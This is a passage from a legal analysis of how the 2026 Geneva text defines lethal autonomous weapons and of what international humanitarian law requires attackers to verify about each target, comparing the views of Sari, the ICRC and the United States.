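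Ireland, which called the exception a loophole, objected for a different reason. It argued that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. In the warship example, a missile that couldn't tell ships apart almost always hit the chosen ship when the ship's position was fresh, but usually hit a different one when the position was old. The crew determined a specific ship in both cases, so the exception would appear to cover both shots. The exception has no equivalent of the American clause about what else is in the seeker's acquisition basket.

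Brazil proposed requiring personnel to determine more than the target, and the Chair displayed the words "and the moment of engagement" on the screen. The United Nations transcript for 1 September records several responses. The United Kingdom preferred to refer to the circumstances of the engagement, and the United States to the timing of the attack. Israel opposed any such condition, arguing that a human who has determined the target has already made the critical judgment. China said that operators cannot know in advance when a passively activated weapon will go off, so the condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Singapore said that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, since the weather may change or the enemy may do something unexpected. It suggested that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances" instead.

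Singapore's wording is the most workable of these, but rather weak. A crew could take account of the fact that their position report would be ten minutes old and fire anyway. When the Chair recorded the Group's understandings on 4 September, he mentioned neither the timing nor the circumstances of an attack.

### The Chair's recorded understanding

In the United Nations transcript, the Chair describes a specific group as "a grouping of targets" that the personnel behind the attack "have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". He contrasts this with a category or class "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage". Choosing only a category or class does not exclude a system from the definition.

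The Chair then asked whether any delegation wanted to speak. Only Türkiye did, and it began by saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25. It nevertheless said in its prepared statement that it understood the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. No delegation objected to or endorsed the Chair's explanation.

The explanation is good evidence of what the words mean, because delegations heard it just before they joined the consensus, but it's weaker evidence than an explanation in the text would have been. The Chair called the paragraph a working characterisation, and a state that dislikes his reading could later argue that its silence did not commit it to anything.

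Norway had given a more detailed reading on 1 September, after hearing the Chair's earlier explanations. It took the exception to cover, for example, one vehicle identified by its licence plate or one convoy moving down a particular road. Members of such a group share an identity because they are together in space and time. But if an operator chose enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, Norway thought the system would fall within the definition, even though a human had picked out each person. In a statement three days later, the Chair neither repeated nor rejected this point.

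### Applying the text to the five instructions

The next table compares the Chair's explanation with Norway's reading and with the wording that Bangladesh supported. "Outside" means the weapon is not a lethal autonomous weapon system for that attack. The missile is assumed to be able to find and attack a tank without human help.

| Instruction | Chair's explanation | Norway's reading | "Group of specific targets" |
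|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This tank | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 2. These six tanks, each on a list | Unclear | Inside, if the tanks are in different places | Outside |
| 3. That column | Outside | Outside | Probably inside |
| 4. Any tank of one type in the box | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 5. Any military vehicle in the box | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The approved list is the hardest case because the wording on both sides of the line fits it. Staff who compile a list of six tanks have determined a grouping of targets, which suggests that the exception applies. But they have also determined "a set of potential targets", particularly if there are only four missiles and the software will choose which tanks to attack.

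Norway's reading gives an odd result here, because the definition then covers a list on which staff have checked every tank but not a column that nobody has examined vehicle by vehicle. This has some justification, since tanks scattered across a region take longer to reach and are harder to watch, so more can change before the missiles arrive. But that is a reason to worry about old information, and it doesn't show that humans failed to select the six tanks.

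It may also matter when the software assigns the missiles. If each missile is launched with one tank assigned to it and cannot switch, each has a specific target, and the exception should apply to each missile if someone has approved the assignments. If the missiles can exchange targets in flight, they look more like one combination "operating together" with six possible targets. It would be sensible to apply the exception when the commander has decided that every tank on the list is to be attacked, but not when she has approved 6,000 vehicles for software to choose from, though the text doesn't make that distinction.

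The column also poses a difficulty, because the Chair's explanation, unlike the United States directive, does not require a group to be "discrete". An enemy army with 600 tanks spread across a province is arguably a formation that the personnel have identified, so a swarm sent to hunt its tanks might fall outside the definition. Norway's condition that the members be together in space and time would prevent this, but the exception would also stop covering a swarm once a formation had scattered.

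Instructions 4 and 5 fall inside the line on every reading of the Geneva text. Including them departs from the United Kingdom's 2018 position that Phalanx, the ship's defensive gun, can detect targets but not select them by its own reasoning. According to Sari, the United Kingdom also thought machines could detect targets without raising the concerns that selecting them might. On that view, a missile searching for one type of tank arguably only detects its target, because the commander has specified what to look for.

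That argument fails under the 2026 text, because a weapon stays within the definition even if a human sets the characteristics of the target. Phalanx seems to fall within it, because the gun picks out individual objects that meet the crew's criteria and can fire at aircraft with people on board. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the Group finished, the United Kingdom warmly welcomes the report and doesn't repeat the distinction it drew in 2018.

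### Capability and intention

The Geneva text and the United States directive draw similar lines. Under both, a particular formation counts as a group, but a class of targets does not. The main difference is that the directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, while the Geneva text goes by what the system can do. The Chair said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", and told the Group that it had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

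Suppose an army buys a missile that could search for tanks by itself, but intends crews to fire it only at tanks they have picked out. The missile can count as semi-autonomous under the directive from the start. The Geneva definition covers it because of what it can do, except when the personnel have determined a specific target. If a crew ignores its orders and sends the missile to search an area for tanks, the Geneva definition covers the attack, even though the army's intention hasn't changed.

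The exception fits awkwardly with the Chair's emphasis on capability, because it depends on whether a crew has chosen the tank, not on what the missile can do. But if capability alone decided which missiles were covered, the exception would have no effect. A missile able to choose its own tanks would be covered even when a crew had chosen one for it, and a missile without that ability would never have been covered. The exception therefore has to be applied to each attack separately.

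During development and testing, personnel have not yet determined a target, so the exception cannot apply. A state should presumably treat a missile that can choose its own targets as an autonomous weapon at that stage, even if it expects crews to use the missile only against specific targets.

Using capability as the test also makes it harder to escape the definition by adding a confirmation button. A drone with a setting that turns the button off can attack without the operator, even if no one means to use it. It is less clear whether a drone is "capable" of this if someone would first have to install new software.

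The test could also cover much more than the missile. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that parts of a network might fall within the definition simply because they can contribute to an attack. For example, software in a reconnaissance drone might find a fuel truck and pass its position to an armed drone, which attacks it. Together the drones identify, select and engage the truck, though neither does all three alone. Covering both drones makes sense, because otherwise a force could avoid the definition by putting the camera and the warhead on separate aircraft. It is harder to say whether every other sensor that could have supplied the position is also part of the weapon.

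The June draft had limited the definition to "functionally integrated" components. The Chair said that "operating together" meant the same. Sari doubts this, because in a loose network the sensor that finds the target and the weapon that attacks it may change from one strike to the next.

### The deleted verification requirement

Paragraph 25 only determines which weapons the rest of the text covers. Other paragraphs set out what states should do with those weapons, and these changed in the final week. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of a requirement for a human to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. They also reportedly had references to predictable and reliable operation removed, along with a provision on ethics.

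This account is second-hand and does not quote the deleted requirement. Austria's statement at the preparatory meeting gives it some support. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it didn't name the delegations or mention verification. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly for the effects of identification, selection and engagement. The same item called for "due regard for ethical considerations". The deleted language may come from that item, although the December version did not plainly require a human to check each target.

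Removing the requirement changes what is allowed when a machine selects the target, but leaves the line between human and machine selection where it was. Under a strict version of the requirement, a missile searching the box would have had to report the tank it found and wait for a person to check it, and that person could have rejected that particular tank. A weapon that always had to wait could hardly be said to attack "without intervention by a human being", so the strict version would have come close to prohibiting the weapons it was meant to regulate. A looser version, which a commander could satisfy with checks before launch, would have changed much less.

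### The Review Conference

The Group recommended that the Convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse its set of elements and decide how the work should continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

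Most countries wanted a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

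Neither news report mentions a change to paragraph 25. Sub-paragraph (c) leaves the definition open to future understandings, so the experts can revisit its wording during the next two years. They could, for example, add a sentence on whether a list of individually approved targets counts as a specific group.

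## What the law requires to be verified about each target

A human can select a target without knowing enough to attack it lawfully. Suppose a commander sees a lorry on a drone's video, guesses from its position near the front that it is carrying ammunition, and orders a missile strike. She has selected that lorry about as specifically as anyone could. But if the drone could easily have made a second pass and she didn't ask for one, she has probably broken the law of armed conflict, even if the lorry was carrying ammunition.

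An attack can also be lawful when no human selected the target. A crew that switches on a ship's Phalanx gun in mid-ocean doesn't select the missile that the gun shoots down an hour later. The crew may still know enough to use the gun lawfully, because almost anything that dives at the ship at a missile's speed will be a weapon. Whether a human selected the target and whether the attack is lawful are therefore separate questions, although a less specific choice usually leaves more to find out about the target after launch.

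### The duty to verify

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that each target is a military objective, that it does not have special protection, as an army ambulance does, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits attacking it.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but Sari, citing an ICRC study, treats the duty as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. The American Law of War Manual likewise directs attackers to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target. Delegations reportedly cut the human check from the Geneva text in September 2026, but that check was separate from this duty, which remains in force.

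"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and military considerations count as well as humanitarian ones. A commander may take into account the danger to a patrol sent for a closer look, or other uses for her only drone. States negotiating the Protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, because they thought that requirement was unrealistic. An attacker who checks properly and is still wrong has therefore not breached the duty.

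The law is less settled on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the risk that a mistake would create.

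These differences matter for a missile that searches for one type of tank in a square kilometre. In the earlier example, about ten in eleven of the objects the software accepted in open country were tanks. That meets Norway's standard, but perhaps not France's. In a town, only about one in eleven were tanks, which would fail all of these standards. The commander could calculate these proportions before launch if somebody had measured the software's error rate and counted the traffic.

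### The four elements of verification

The treaty doesn't list the steps that verification involves, but Sari finds four. For an attack on a tank, they are as follows.

1. Gather information. Somebody has to look at the object and at what is happening around it.

2. Judge whether the information is reliable. A report may be old, or the enemy may have put out an inflatable decoy.

3. Characterise the target in law. This means deciding whether the object, on these facts, is a military objective that the attacker may strike.

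4. Identify the individual target. Somebody or something must confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three steps were about.

Only the legal characterisation appears expressly in the article. Sari infers the rest from its wording, its drafting history and the practice of states.

His argument depends mostly on the fourth element. He maintains that the duty applies to the actual object attacked, not to its class. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not help a commander tell whether the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 draft had already required attackers to make sure these were "duly identified".

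Sari also relies on two judgments of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the Strugar case, on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges would not accept a claim without evidence that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the appeal judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and instead considered who had been the target in each incident. Both cases support Sari's view that general beliefs about a place are not enough. Neither involved a weapon that could check targets itself, so they do not show whether a person must check each target.

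The duty to verify also continues until the attack. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit using it moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. The six tanks under instruction 2 therefore need another check before the missiles strike, however carefully staff compiled the list.

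If the commander has chosen one tank, she can complete all four elements by confirming, just before firing, that the tank in view is the one in the file. Under instruction 4, she can establish only that tanks of this type are military objectives. Sari concludes that she cannot fully meet the duty at launch, because there is no particular tank for her to identify. Under instruction 3, how much she can verify about the column depends on what she has seen. If a drone operator has looked at each vehicle, most of the verification is done. If she has only a radar report of twenty moving objects, the submunitions will have to distinguish a tank from an ambulance, which they may be unable to do.

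### The Harpy and a more capable bomb

Sari uses two cases to show how people and machines might share the four elements. The first is the Harpy, which seeks out radars. The second is a hypothetical bomb, modelled on the SPICE-250, that searches an area for two classes of target.

| Element | Harpy | Bomb modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply a library of hostile signals; the weapon detects signals in its area | People supply profiles of the target types; the weapon searches the area with a camera |
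| Judging reliability | People fix how certain a match must be; the weapon applies that level | The same, but the weapon compares learned visual features |
| Characterising in law | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software changes the profiles |
| Identifying the individual target | The weapon | The weapon, which must also keep track of the target until impact |

Sari considers the Harpy's share modest, because it only has to match emissions and it dives as soon as it has a match. The bomb has to identify targets by appearance. If it recognizes a self-propelled gun by its long barrel and tracks, it might mistake a tracked drilling rig for one. The bomb may also learn as it operates. If it adjusts its own target profiles, or the certainty it needs for a match, it starts to change what counts as a lawful target as well as finding objects that qualify.

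He slightly overstates the Harpy's reliability. A decoy that transmitted an exact copy of a hostile signal would match perfectly. A human analyst might question why an air-defence radar was in a hospital car park, but the Harpy just compares the signal with its library. Matching a signal to a required level of certainty is only part of judging whether the evidence is reliable.

Sari argues that the article does not reserve any of the four elements for humans. An attacker could delegate all of them to a machine that verified targets well enough, provided the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. But if people could feasibly do some of the checking more reliably, the duty to do everything feasible would normally require them to do it. For example, a crew with a working video link and five minutes to spare should look at the tank the missile has found. If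 the target is an incoming rocket, waiting for a person to look may leave too little time to intercept it.

### Whether people can finish the checks before launch

The ICRC, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), takes a different view of timing, treating each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Humans must judge whether attacks are lawful, and the weapon strikes without them once it is active, so they must do this before activating it. They must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the search area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

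This is a very demanding test, and the ICRC thinks attackers can meet it only under tight limits. One limit is on the class of target. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so they will probably still be lawful targets when the weapon detects them. A civilian truck carrying soldiers is a military objective only while the army is using it that way. An hour later, a similar truck may be full of people fleeing the fighting. In August 2026 the ICRC was still urging states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks.

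Sari replies that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it allows only humans to make the legal assessments, and no human can assess a target that nobody has found. The ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion, so Sari thinks it must give up the premise that only humans may make the assessments.

The ICRC could reasonably reply, however, that a commander can check every possible target without knowing which one will be hit. If she has established that the only objects in the box that could trigger the missile are enemy tanks, she knows that it will hit an enemy tank, although she doesn't know which. This seems to serve every purpose of identifying the individual tank, as long as the contents of the box don't change. But if the box may also contain tractors that the software could mistake for tanks, Sari is right, because the lawfulness of the strike then depends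 on the software telling them apart in flight, which the commander cannot do in advance.

Sari and the ICRC disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both have people define the class of targets before launch, and the ICRC also wants someone to be able to stop the weapon afterwards. Their main conflict is over software that makes context-dependent judgments, such as whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees. Sari would let an attacker rely on a drone to make that distinction if it was accurate enough and no person could feasibly do better. The ICRC would object even to an accurate drone, because it holds that humans cannot delegate the decision that something is a military objective.

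The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the GGE, starts from how specific the commander's intention is and describes three uses of autonomous functions.

- The weapon helps to carry out an intention to strike a specific target or target group. The law then applies almost exactly as it would to an unguided weapon.
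- The machine supplies information that a person uses in choosing a target. Whether the person may rely on it depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other evidence there is, and how urgent the decision is.
- The weapon selects and engages specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when she activated it.

Instructions 4 and 5 are examples of the third use. The United States thinks such attacks can be lawful if the commander intends to attack potential military objectives and the weapon can direct force against them reliably enough. It also warns that a weapon developed for the first use may cause unexpected problems when used for the third. For example, a missile tested only on tanks in plain view may be a poor choice for searching a valley.

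The United States disagrees with the ICRC about timing more directly than Sari does, because it suggests that activating a weapon might not be an "attack" at all. Its disagreement with Sari is less obvious. The 2019 paper does not mention a separate duty to verify each object, and it treats the commander's intention and the weapon's reliability as enough to distinguish military from civilian targets. A weapon can hardly be reliable in this sense unless it identifies individual objects correctly, so in practice Sari might require much the same weapon. But he would count the weapon's identification of objects as part of the commander's legal duty, and would require a human check whenever one was feasible and better.

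### When the chosen target is a place

Sometimes the commander can verify her target before launch because the target is a piece of ground. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC says that a hill, for example, may qualify without being military by nature. A narrow mountain pass could qualify if enemy tanks had to come through it and closing it would delay them.

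The 25 km² box in instruction 4 doesn't qualify merely because it may contain tanks, since the commander would gain nothing by destroying the fields between them.

The United States suggests that when an area is a military objective, a commander could use a weapon that selects its own targets against the area, for instance to divert enemy forces from it. This is convincing if the force is directed at the area itself, as when artillery blocks a mountain pass with rubble. But a missile that circles above the pass and waits for tanks strikes vehicles rather than the pass. A bus does not become a military objective by driving through, so a person or a machine must still check each vehicle.

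The United States compares such weapons with anti-tank mines, which armed forces may lawfully lay without having a specific tank in mind. It adds that a weapon able to recognise enemy forces could be more discriminating than a marked minefield or artillery fire. That is a good reason to prefer the weapon to the mines, but it doesn't make the pass the weapon's target.

Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separated and distinct military objectives as a single objective when they are in a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians. Suppose an army has a barracks, a fuel depot and a radio station in a town, each on a plot 100 metres square, scattered over one square kilometre. Together they cover 3% of that area. If an attacker could treat the whole square kilometre as one objective, the other 97% of the ground he bombarded would be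 mostly houses and streets.

This rule does not by itself prohibit sending one missile to search the town for one tank, because hitting one vehicle is not the same as bombarding everything around it. But the commander has not verified her target if she can show only that there were military objectives somewhere in town. If she sent fifty drones to strike anything military there, with warheads large enough to wreck the neighbouring houses, the attack would come much closer to the bombardment that the article prohibits.

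### Weighing civilian harm around an unknown target

A strike on a verified tank is still unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The same strike can be lawful when the tank is in an empty field and unlawful when it is outside a clinic. The military advantage also varies, since destroying a tank that is leading an assault is worth more than destroying one that has run out of fuel.

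Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected its target, and that nobody can finish the assessment before then. He offers three ways to comply. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person to make the assessment, though this slows the attack. It could make the assessment itself, but he thinks current software isn't good enough. Or its designers could make it abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This last option is the least demanding technically, but the weapon might abort a great many attacks and would have difficulty avoiding all damage to civilian property.

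The wording of the rule supports the ICRC's position on timing. It prohibits launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and people can form expectations about a target they haven't found. The United States also has the commander judge the risk when she activates the weapon. But the ICRC requires every possible strike to be proportionate, while the United States refers to the overall risk from activating the weapon.

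Suppose a tank is equally likely to be hiding in any of ten places in the box, and the missile will attack it wherever it finds it. At nine of them, nobody else would be hurt. The tenth is beside a school, where a strike would probably kill 20 people. The average is two deaths, and a commander who used that average might accept the risk for an important tank. Under the ICRC's test, she could not launch if killing 20 people would be excessive, because one of the possible strikes would be unlawful. On Sari's account, the missile would have to break off the attack at the school or get a new assessment.

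The United States does not say that commanders should use an average, and it requires further feasible precautions even when the expected harm isn't excessive. An obvious precaution would be to redraw the box to exclude the school. If the missile stayed inside the new box and nothing else changed, the commander could judge the remaining possible strikes in advance without knowing which would happen.

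How long such a judgment holds depends on how soon civilians could reach the area. Suppose a drone surveys a box of one square kilometre and finds no civilians inside it or within 500 metres of its edge. Someone walking at 5 km/h would need six minutes to reach the box, but a car at 60 km/h would need only 30 seconds. For a 30-minute search, the commander would have to know that no car within 30 km was heading for the box, or close the roads. The ICRC reports that armed forces already use barriers to keep civilians out of areas where some autonomous weapons are active. A barrier can help more than a smaller box, because cars on an open road may enter even a small box between the missile's launch and its arrival.
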